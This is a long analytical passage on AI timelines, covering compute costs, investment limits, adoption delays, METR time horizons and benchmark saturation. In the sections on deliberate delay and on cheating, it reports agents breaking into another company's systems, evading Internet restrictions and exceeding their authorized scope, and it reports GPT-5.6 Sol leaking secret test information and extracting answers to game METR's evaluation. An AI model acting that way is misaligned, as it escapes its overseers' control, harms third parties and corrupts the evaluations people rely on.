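Alexander agrees that companies have little reason to bet on a new approach while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he thinks they would try the existing alternatives within months, with enormous computing resources already available. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time went into building larger models, work that companies would not have to repeat. His estimate may be too optimistic, since a new kind of system could need different chips or data that nobody has collected.

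Byrnes goes further and expects a new approach that works more like the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that getting from seemingly irrelevant AI to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research. This resembles the single "key" that Yudkowsky expected in 2008. Byrnes admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with the potential for huge profits, though his examples of exceptions include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The recent history of AI is also evidence against his view, because language models improved gradually and in public. But if he is right, the lack of a promising alternative today doesn't show that human-level AI is far away, because the approach that succeeds would look unpromising until shortly before it worked.

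In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with a researcher who expects AGI soon, Tsvi argues only that AGI within ten years is not extremely likely, and that people who worry about its dangers should therefore also plan for a longer wait. The possibility of a missing idea is a good reason to accept both claims. It is a much weaker reason to be confident that the wait will last decades, because nobody can say which idea is missing or show that it will be hard to find.

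## Could money, computing power or slow adoption delay transformative AI by decades?

Even if current systems aren't missing any essential idea, a shortage of money, chips or electricity could slow AI progress before it reaches human level, because better systems have needed far more computing power every year. Another argument for a long timeline is that even if capable AI is invented soon, its effects will be delayed because firms, hospitals and courts will take decades to reorganize around it.

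### What growth in computing power costs

The philosopher Toby Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving a language model's error takes about a million times as much computation. A small fall in error can make a model much more useful, but steady improvement requires exponential growth in computing power unless better methods reduce the computation needed.

Developers have achieved that growth so far. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, so spending on a training run must rise about 3.4-fold a year to sustain the trend, close to the 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs that Epoch AI reports. If a training run costs $1 billion today and costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a run would cost $43 billion in three years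 and $525 billion in five. Within ten years, a single run would cost more than the world economy produces in a year.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than this. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading developers have outpaced the supply by training for longer and taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and their computing power quadrupled each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their computing power could grow little faster than the world's total.

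Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The table shows how fast this investment would have to rise from 2027 if chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year.

| Year | Spending if new computing power grows 4-fold a year | Spending if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
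| 2029 | $7.2 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| 2030 | $19 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| 2031 | $52 trillion | $7.9 trillion |

Fourfold growth would require spending roughly 15% of world output by 2030. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI starts to dramatically speed up the whole economy. Even at 2.5-fold growth, spending would reach about 6% of world output by 2031. The present trend will therefore probably end within several years, unless AI has begun to pay for itself on an enormous scale by then.

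The length of this delay depends on how much more computation AI needs. Suppose transformative AI needs 1,000 times as much as today's largest training run. If the computation used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, it will reach that level in a little over four years. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, it will take seven and a half years, and if spending stops rising and only the chips improve, about 17. If AI needs a million times as much computation, the three waits are about 9, 15 and 35 years. A shortage of money can therefore add decades to a forecast, but only if the forecast already assumes that AI has a long way to go.

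Better algorithms would shorten all these waits. If each year they doubled what a given amount of computation achieves, the 17-year wait would fall to about six years. But in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025) doubts that algorithms would keep improving at their present pace without more computing power. He argues that researchers need large experiments to discover the most important improvements, many of which work only in large systems.

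### Limits on investment, chips and electricity

Investment had not slowed by 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that the largest cloud companies were on course to spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. The leading AI developers earn much less. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion, and The Business Times reported the same month that OpenAI's had passed $40 billion. Together this is about a seventh of the spending planned for 2026. Cloud companies also buy chips for advertising, recommendations and many other customers, so this comparison overstates the gap. But Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that by the third quarter of 2026, five of these companies would together spend more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Further growth in spending depends on borrowing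 or on much more revenue.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI computing power. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of loans for it. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charged 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the rest, which also ranks lower for repayment. Another $15.2 billion, partly guaranteed by Google, will pay for five data centres.

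Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. But The Information, a technology news site, reports that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost $50 billion, and a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, for a total of about $7 trillion. The two claims concern different amounts of money. Lenders who supply $50 billion when two rich companies guarantee the debt may not supply a hundred times as much. The guarantors also earn money from AI, so a slump in demand would weaken both them and the borrower.

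In 2026 developers had more trouble getting computing power than finding customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers faced usage limits and outages in April because the company did not have enough servers. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% that year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. But supply can still grow in bursts. Broadcom doubled the total computing power of the Google chips it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

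Electricity sets a later limit. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three times as much as a year earlier, and the company expects more than ten gigawatts in 2027. If it had 12 gigawatts at the end of that year and capacity kept tripling annually, it would need 324 gigawatts by the end of 2030, about two-thirds of current average US electricity use. Builders can finish a gigawatt data centre in about two years, so power need not prevent the next few increases, but one company's demand can't keep tripling into the 2030s.

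### The cost of longer reasoning

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. Since then they have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. They also let the finished model reason longer before it answers. In October 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that both methods would soon become too expensive to produce much more progress.

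His main evidence was a chart that OpenAI had published with its first reasoning model, o1. On a test of competition mathematics, 100 times as much computation at run time raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a rise from 20% to 80% takes two successive increases of 100 times, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

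Developers could afford large increases in reinforcement learning at first because they had spent so little on it. Ord estimates that the first millionfold increase no more than doubled the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. He calculates that for xAI's Grok 4, this would mean replacing each of 200,000 chips with five data centres and using five years of the world's electricity.

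Longer reasoning would still be available, but the developer has to pay for it every time somebody uses the model. Training costs the same however many people use the model, whereas reasoning 30 times as long makes the model cost about 30 times as much to run for each user. According to 80,000 Hours, more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think, which is why many analysts took that improvement for a one-off gain. Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 onwards. He still thinks transformative AI is probably only about a decade away, so he doesn't use the argument to support a wait of many decades.

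Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges that new abilities can be expensive at first but argues that they soon become cheap. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that pace, GPT-6 Astra's cost of about $340 per ARC-AGI-3 game would fall within two years to the $18 that ARC Prize paid a successful human player.

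Epoch AI also thinks Ord read too much into OpenAI's chart, which has no numbers on its horizontal axis. Better training algorithms can more than double the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Doubling that gain would cut Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100.

The cost of using AI may fall less in ordinary work than on benchmarks. Developers often make a cheap model by training it to imitate an expensive one, and such models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had come from using more expensive models. These findings are compatible, because the newest abilities may stay expensive while older ones become cheap.

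Employers care whether AI costs less than a person. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that the cost of AI relative to human labour had not risen from one frontier model to the next, for tasks at the edge of what each could do. Longer tasks use more computation, but they also take people more hours. The length of task that AI could complete doubled about every three months even when its budget was capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost. This is good evidence that rising run-time costs did not drive the recent gains, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown after 2027, when developers may have used up the cheap increases in reinforcement learning.

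### Erdil's twenty-year forecast

Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, expected in 2025 that AI would take about 20 years to automate all remote work. He put the chance of it happening within ten years at about 30%. He based his forecast on revenue because no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do.

People who could work from home earn about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, and Erdil estimated from this that they earn about $20 trillion worldwide. He assumed AI would bring in that much revenue once it did all their work. Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, would have reached that figure in seven or eight years if its revenue had kept growing at the same percentage rate, but Erdil expected the rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling of revenue. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s, but over more than two decades after the dotcom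 boom, it doubled at most twice more in real terms.

Nvidia's growth has not slowed in this way yet. Fortune reported in August 2026 that the company's quarterly revenue had reached $96 billion, 106% more than a year earlier. At that rate, its annual revenue would reach $20 trillion around early 2032. If its growth rate now starts to fall by 30% with each doubling, it would get there in about 2041. Most of Erdil's long timeline therefore comes from the slowdown he expects. The spending limits are a good reason to expect one, but it has not appeared in sixteen months of data.

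The $20 trillion threshold may also be too high. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of present wages, it would bring in only $2 trillion. Erdil replies that AI will at first cost about as much as the people it replaces. He pointed out that the industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100, the Nvidia chip used as a unit of AI computing power. That figure had not grown since ChatGPT appeared, although the models had improved greatly. Anthropic's 2026 results are evidence against this pattern. Its revenue rose about fivefold in the first five months of the year, while its quarterly spending on computing reportedly rose from about $3 billion to $6 billion. One company may not represent the industry, but its results show that better models can bring in much more revenue per chip.

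Erdil also assumed that AI would need at least as much computation as the brains of the workers it replaces. He puts a brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of one H100. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Matching all 8 billion or so human brains would take 400 times as many. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, that would happen by about mid-2032, but spending would then be about $13 trillion a year. Remote workers are a minority of humanity, so AI might not need to match every brain. The estimate for a single brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

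### How quickly firms can use capable AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and people and firms have to learn to use those products well. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big productivity gains came almost forty years after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned their factories to put a small motor at each machine.

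Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new systems slowly, even those that do well on benchmarks.

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the share of work in the economy that AI could affect (about 20%), the share of that work that firms could profitably automate within the decade (about 23%), and the resulting cost savings (about 15%).

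Acemoglu's figures already look low. The 23% came from research on computer vision, and the price of AI has fallen quickly since then. The savings came from early experiments with tasks such as writing and customer service, before AI agents could do long programming jobs. But even if AI could affect half of all work, and firms automated all of that at a saving of 30%, productivity would rise by 15% in a decade, or about 1.4% a year. That would be a remarkable boom, but not an industrial revolution. People who expect transformative AI expect it to do more than make existing work cheaper, but Acemoglu's formula counts only those savings. It leaves out the possibility that AI changes how people make scientific discoveries.

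The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will pass 50% in about five years and 90% in about eleven. If adoption follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, it will reach those levels a year or two sooner. The survey counts a firm that uses AI to write its emails the same as one that has rebuilt itself around AI, so deeper change will take longer.

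Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that, after adoption, AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan describes their study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Making software also requires deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the code, and persuading people to use it.

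Steps other than coding can limit how much AI speeds up software releases. If coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, developers can produce about 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, they could produce only about 56% more unless the other 64% of the work also became faster.

But AI may be able to speed up those steps too. An AI system can connect itself to a firm's old software, train the staff and test its own work, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. New companies can also organize themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold in five months, which could not have happened if every customer had needed years to adapt.

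Much of that growth came from programming, where customers already work on computers and can test the results quickly. If AI speeds its own adoption, it should do so there first, yet Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose far less than coding activity. If that gap narrows over the next few years, it would be strong evidence for rapid adoption. AI can also do less to shorten delays outside a firm's control, such as a court case or a medical trial that must follow patients for five years.

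### Deliberate delay

AI companies and governments may also choose to slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

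OpenAI stopped training again in September, after an agent evaded the restrictions on its Internet access during training. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training its most capable models only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests, according to Reuters. But its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by mid-November, when Epoch AI published its tests of the model. Withholding version 6.1 therefore delayed public access to a better Astra by about seven weeks at most.

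A coordinated slowdown could last longer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself. Governments have been less willing. In the same month, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, and the safety accord that he and six technology companies signed is voluntary. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

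A two-year ban on large training runs would delay AI by two years at most, and by less if companies kept buying chips and used them all when the ban ended. A lasting limit on growth would cause a much longer delay. If an agreement held the growth of training computation to 50% a year, a thousandfold increase would take 17 years instead of about four.

Governments have previously slowed a major technology for decades. US regulators approved no new nuclear reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012, though high costs and weak demand also discouraged builders. But other countries kept building reactors, and a similar pause in one country's AI development would let a rival take the lead. A slowdown lasting decades would have to survive several changes of government in the United States, and China would have to keep cooperating. It would also become harder to enforce each year, as better algorithms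 let developers build equally capable systems with fewer chips.

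## What do measurements of AI progress show?

A shortage of money or chips can delay transformative AI only by slowing progress, so forecasters need to know how fast AI is improving and whether progress is slowing. No single test can measure this for long. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes what usually happens: models soon answer nearly everything correctly, researchers write a harder test, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old ones. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by ranking tasks by how long people take to do them.

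### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). By 2026 METR was using 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours.

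METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI model a set of software tools and runs it six times on each task. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Next, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

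If *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people *t* hours is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, puts its 80% horizon at four hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, *b* is 1, and the curve predicts success on 67% of eight-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks.

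A model with a 16-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people 16 hours, though AI agents usually finish much faster than people. That success rate is an average, and the model's chances vary from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR first estimated at a little over two hours. Among tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who were new to the task, and an employee who already knew the project would often need much less time.

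### From minutes to a working week

The table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models of the past few years.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
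| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long to measure reliably |

The first five rows come from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons with more tasks. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered GPT-5's horizon to about three hours. The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) notes that Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of the leading model two months earlier. Its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or METR's tasks had happened to favour the model.

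The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on where the trend line starts. In METR's January update, it was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. These rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. The 89-day estimate is based on the fewest models, and it also depends on METR's choice of tasks. With the older set of tasks, the estimate for the same period was 109 days. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for GPT-4 and raised its estimate for GPT-5, which made the line between them steeper.

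Some people expected the faster pace to be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. Ord had made a similar argument about the cost of reinforcement learning. In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. That rate is within the range of the earlier estimates, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared. But METR had estimated most of the human times for its new tasks rather than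 measuring them.

### How long until a year of work?

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, which is about seven doublings from 16 hours (16 × 2⁷ = 2,048). Counting from spring 2026, the best models would reach a one-year horizon in spring 2030 if the horizon doubles every seven months, since seven doublings would take 49 months. Doubling every four months would take 28 months, until summer 2028, and doubling every 89 days would take about 20 months, until around the end of 2027. If we start instead from Astra's working week of about 40 hours in September 2026 and use the latest doubling time, we get May 2028.

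An error in the starting value has a fairly small effect on the projected date. The highest plausible horizon for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lowest, but that is only 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months if each doubling takes four months.

The required success rate matters more. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar. METR also reports an 80% horizon, but not a 99% horizon, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. On the curve for Mythos Preview, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes. The table shows how long it would take to reach a one-year horizon at each success rate if the curve keeps its shape.

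| Success rate on year-long tasks | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 49 months | 28 months | 20 months |
| 80% | 9.0 | 63 months | 36 months | 26 months |
| 99% | 13.6 | 95 months | 54 months | 40 months |

The last row extrapolates the formula far beyond anything METR has measured, and other models have flatter curves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes on METR's older tasks. By the formula, its 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. Still, even requiring 99% success adds years, not decades, to the forecast, unless the doublings slow down.

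The time needed for seven more doublings depends heavily on how much they slow down. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% longer than the one before, all seven take a little over four years. If each takes 50% longer, they take nearly eleven years, and if each takes twice as long, 42 years. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. But data from the steep part of an S-shaped curve can't be used to predict where the curve will level off, so this good fit doesn't rule out a slowdown.

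Limits on spending could cause a slowdown. Suppose that each doubling of the horizon requires the same percentage increase in training computation, and that a fivefold increase a year produces a doubling every four months. If growth in computation fell to 2.5-fold a year, the doubling time would rise to about seven months, and the wait for a one-year horizon would be about four years. If spending stopped rising and only chips improved, each doubling would take about 16 months, and the wait would be more than nine years. A wait of several decades would require another obstacle.

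### What METR's tasks leave out

The extrapolation also assumes that other work resembles METR's tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are so unlike real work that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR acknowledges most of the differences he describes. A program can score every task, none of the tasks involves dealing with other people or AI agents, and mistakes have severe consequences in only a few. When METR had people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scores, the models did much worse.

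This lowers the horizon but doesn't necessarily change how fast it grows. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer. It found similar exponential growth from very different starting points, although the data for many of these tasks were less reliable. If the horizon in some field is a thousand times shorter than in software, that field is ten doublings behind. If each doubling took four months, the field would reach software's present level in a little over three years. A long timeline therefore requires slow growth in these fields as well as a low starting point.

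Witkin also criticizes METR's human times, which come from a small sample that he considers biased. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. If all the times were twice as long as they should be, correcting them would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. But if METR overestimates the time for week-long tasks by a much larger factor than for one-hour tasks, its data make progress look faster than it is.

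The November update also included tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some progress on the design task. A year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar", but it rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". METR has too few judgment tasks to calculate a doubling time for them.

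#### When models cheat

In June 2026, METR (2026) could not give a reliable horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR used for scoring. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

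METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but this removed the data for several of the longest tasks and left an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

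The lowest and highest figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. An employer who wants a working program would prefer METR's usual rule, since a model that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But the model might have succeeded in some of the runs that METR scored as failures if it had attempted the task honestly. Sol's true ability may be above 11.3 hours, though METR concluded that Sol was not much more capable than other leading models.

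### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI measures progress by combining the results of many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability and each benchmark a level of difficulty, then estimates the levels that best fit all the scores. It can then compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models share benchmarks with both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

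On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Using its own version of the index, OpenAI calculated a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

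Naam writes that, among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five-point rise in the index. At 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon should double about every four months. This does not independently confirm METR's doubling time, because the five-point rule comes from METR's results. But the index kept rising at about the same pace in mid-2026, when METR had too few hard tasks to measure the best models. Together, the two measures make it unlikely that METR missed a slowdown then, at least on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

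Those tasks may exaggerate how general the progress is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately trained models for these subjects, where a computer can easily check the answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth test, in which models had no external tools, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

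A single company's progress can also speed up while the frontier advances at a steady rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals.

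The index alone can't predict when human-level AI will arrive, because nobody knows what score human-level AI would get. At the present pace, the best models would reach 200 points in a little over two years and 500 points in more than twenty. The benchmarks behind the index provide no evidence that either score would correspond to human-level AI.

### How quickly models exhaust hard tests

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI published in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* also reports this score, which OpenAI rounds to 98%.

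The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath, and a model can't get credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong. But even if the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% overall would mean only about 9% on the rest, so better problems explain very little of the rise.

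Such a rapid rise can also happen without progress accelerating. Scores on a test typically follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows, with slow gains near 0% and 100% and fast ones in between. On a standard curve of this kind, if ability improved at a constant rate while scores rose from 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, scores would go from 10% to 90% in about nine of those fourteen months.

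This makes a low score weak evidence that transformative AI is far off. Someone who saw models fail 95% of these problems in July 2025 might have concluded that AI would not be able to do research mathematics for decades. As with ARC-AGI-3, low scores at launch mostly reflect how the designers chose the tasks.

A perfect score on a benchmark is also weak evidence that transformative AI is near. According to Second Thoughts, language models beat people on one reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most work. Each FrontierMath problem had a clear question and an answer that a computer could check. Mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and a perfect score on FrontierMath wouldn't show that a model can do this.

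Harder tests are also becoming expensive. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. Each doubling of task length doubles the hours. Without such tests, researchers and sceptics alike lose the evidence that could show a model is still far from some dangerous or useful ability.

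### Which long timelines the data contradict

Many of Aaronson's colleagues predicted in 2023 that language models would soon plateau. They were wrong about the next three years, when the 50% horizon on METR's tasks grew more than 250-fold. Growth this fast should also shorten a forecast that transformative AI is thousands of years away, unless the forecaster had expected such growth.

Even people who extrapolate trends have underestimated recent progress. One research group measures the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this time horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra was close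 to the limit of what the group's tasks could measure, but even the lowest estimate, eight minutes, was ahead of the forecast for 2028.

Other arguments for a long wait are consistent with everything METR and Epoch AI have measured. A model could have a one-year time horizon on software tasks and still be unable to learn a particular job from its colleagues, control a robot in a crowded kitchen, or shorten a five-year medical trial. Faster growth in the time horizons METR measures would not rebut Acemoglu's argument, which is about how much firms gain from AI, or Narayanan and Kapoor's, which is about how fast firms can adopt it.

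A sceptic can also argue that AI is improving much more slowly on messy work than on benchmarks. If horizons on messy work double only every two years, ten more doublings will take twenty years, however quickly models improve on benchmarks. Naam thinks the gap is already wide and growing, because the 80% horizon that OpenAI's researchers see in their own work is about 33 times shorter than benchmarks suggest. At four months per doubling, that gap would represent only about 20 months of progress, so whether it keeps growing matters more than its current size.

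## Will AI that does AI research bring the date closer?

Anyone who extends METR's time-horizon trend assumes that AI will keep improving at its recent pace. Many people with short timelines expect it to improve faster, because AI systems have begun to do AI research. Good's feedback loop can start before any machine surpasses people, since even a program that just saves researchers time speeds up the work on its successor.

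AI that does AI research brings human-level AI closer only if it speeds up research before human-level AI exists. If it helps little until it can replace human researchers entirely, human-level AI will arrive no sooner, although superintelligence may then follow much sooner.

### How fast the loop runs

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research on a fixed number of chips. The company's software efficiency is the amount of AI work it gets from each chip, so doubling it lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

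At *r* = 0.5, efficiency doubles once for every two doublings of cumulative research. If the company has done 100 units of research, it needs 300 more to double its efficiency and another 1,200 to double it again. The second doubling takes four times as much work, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes twice as long. At *r* = 2, the company needs 41 more units for the first doubling and 59 for the second. That is 1.41 times as much work for twice as many researchers, so the second doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the first.

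In general, each doubling of efficiency multiplies cumulative research by 2^(1/*r*), so each takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. The number of researchers doubles each time, which gives

time for the next doubling / time for the last = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

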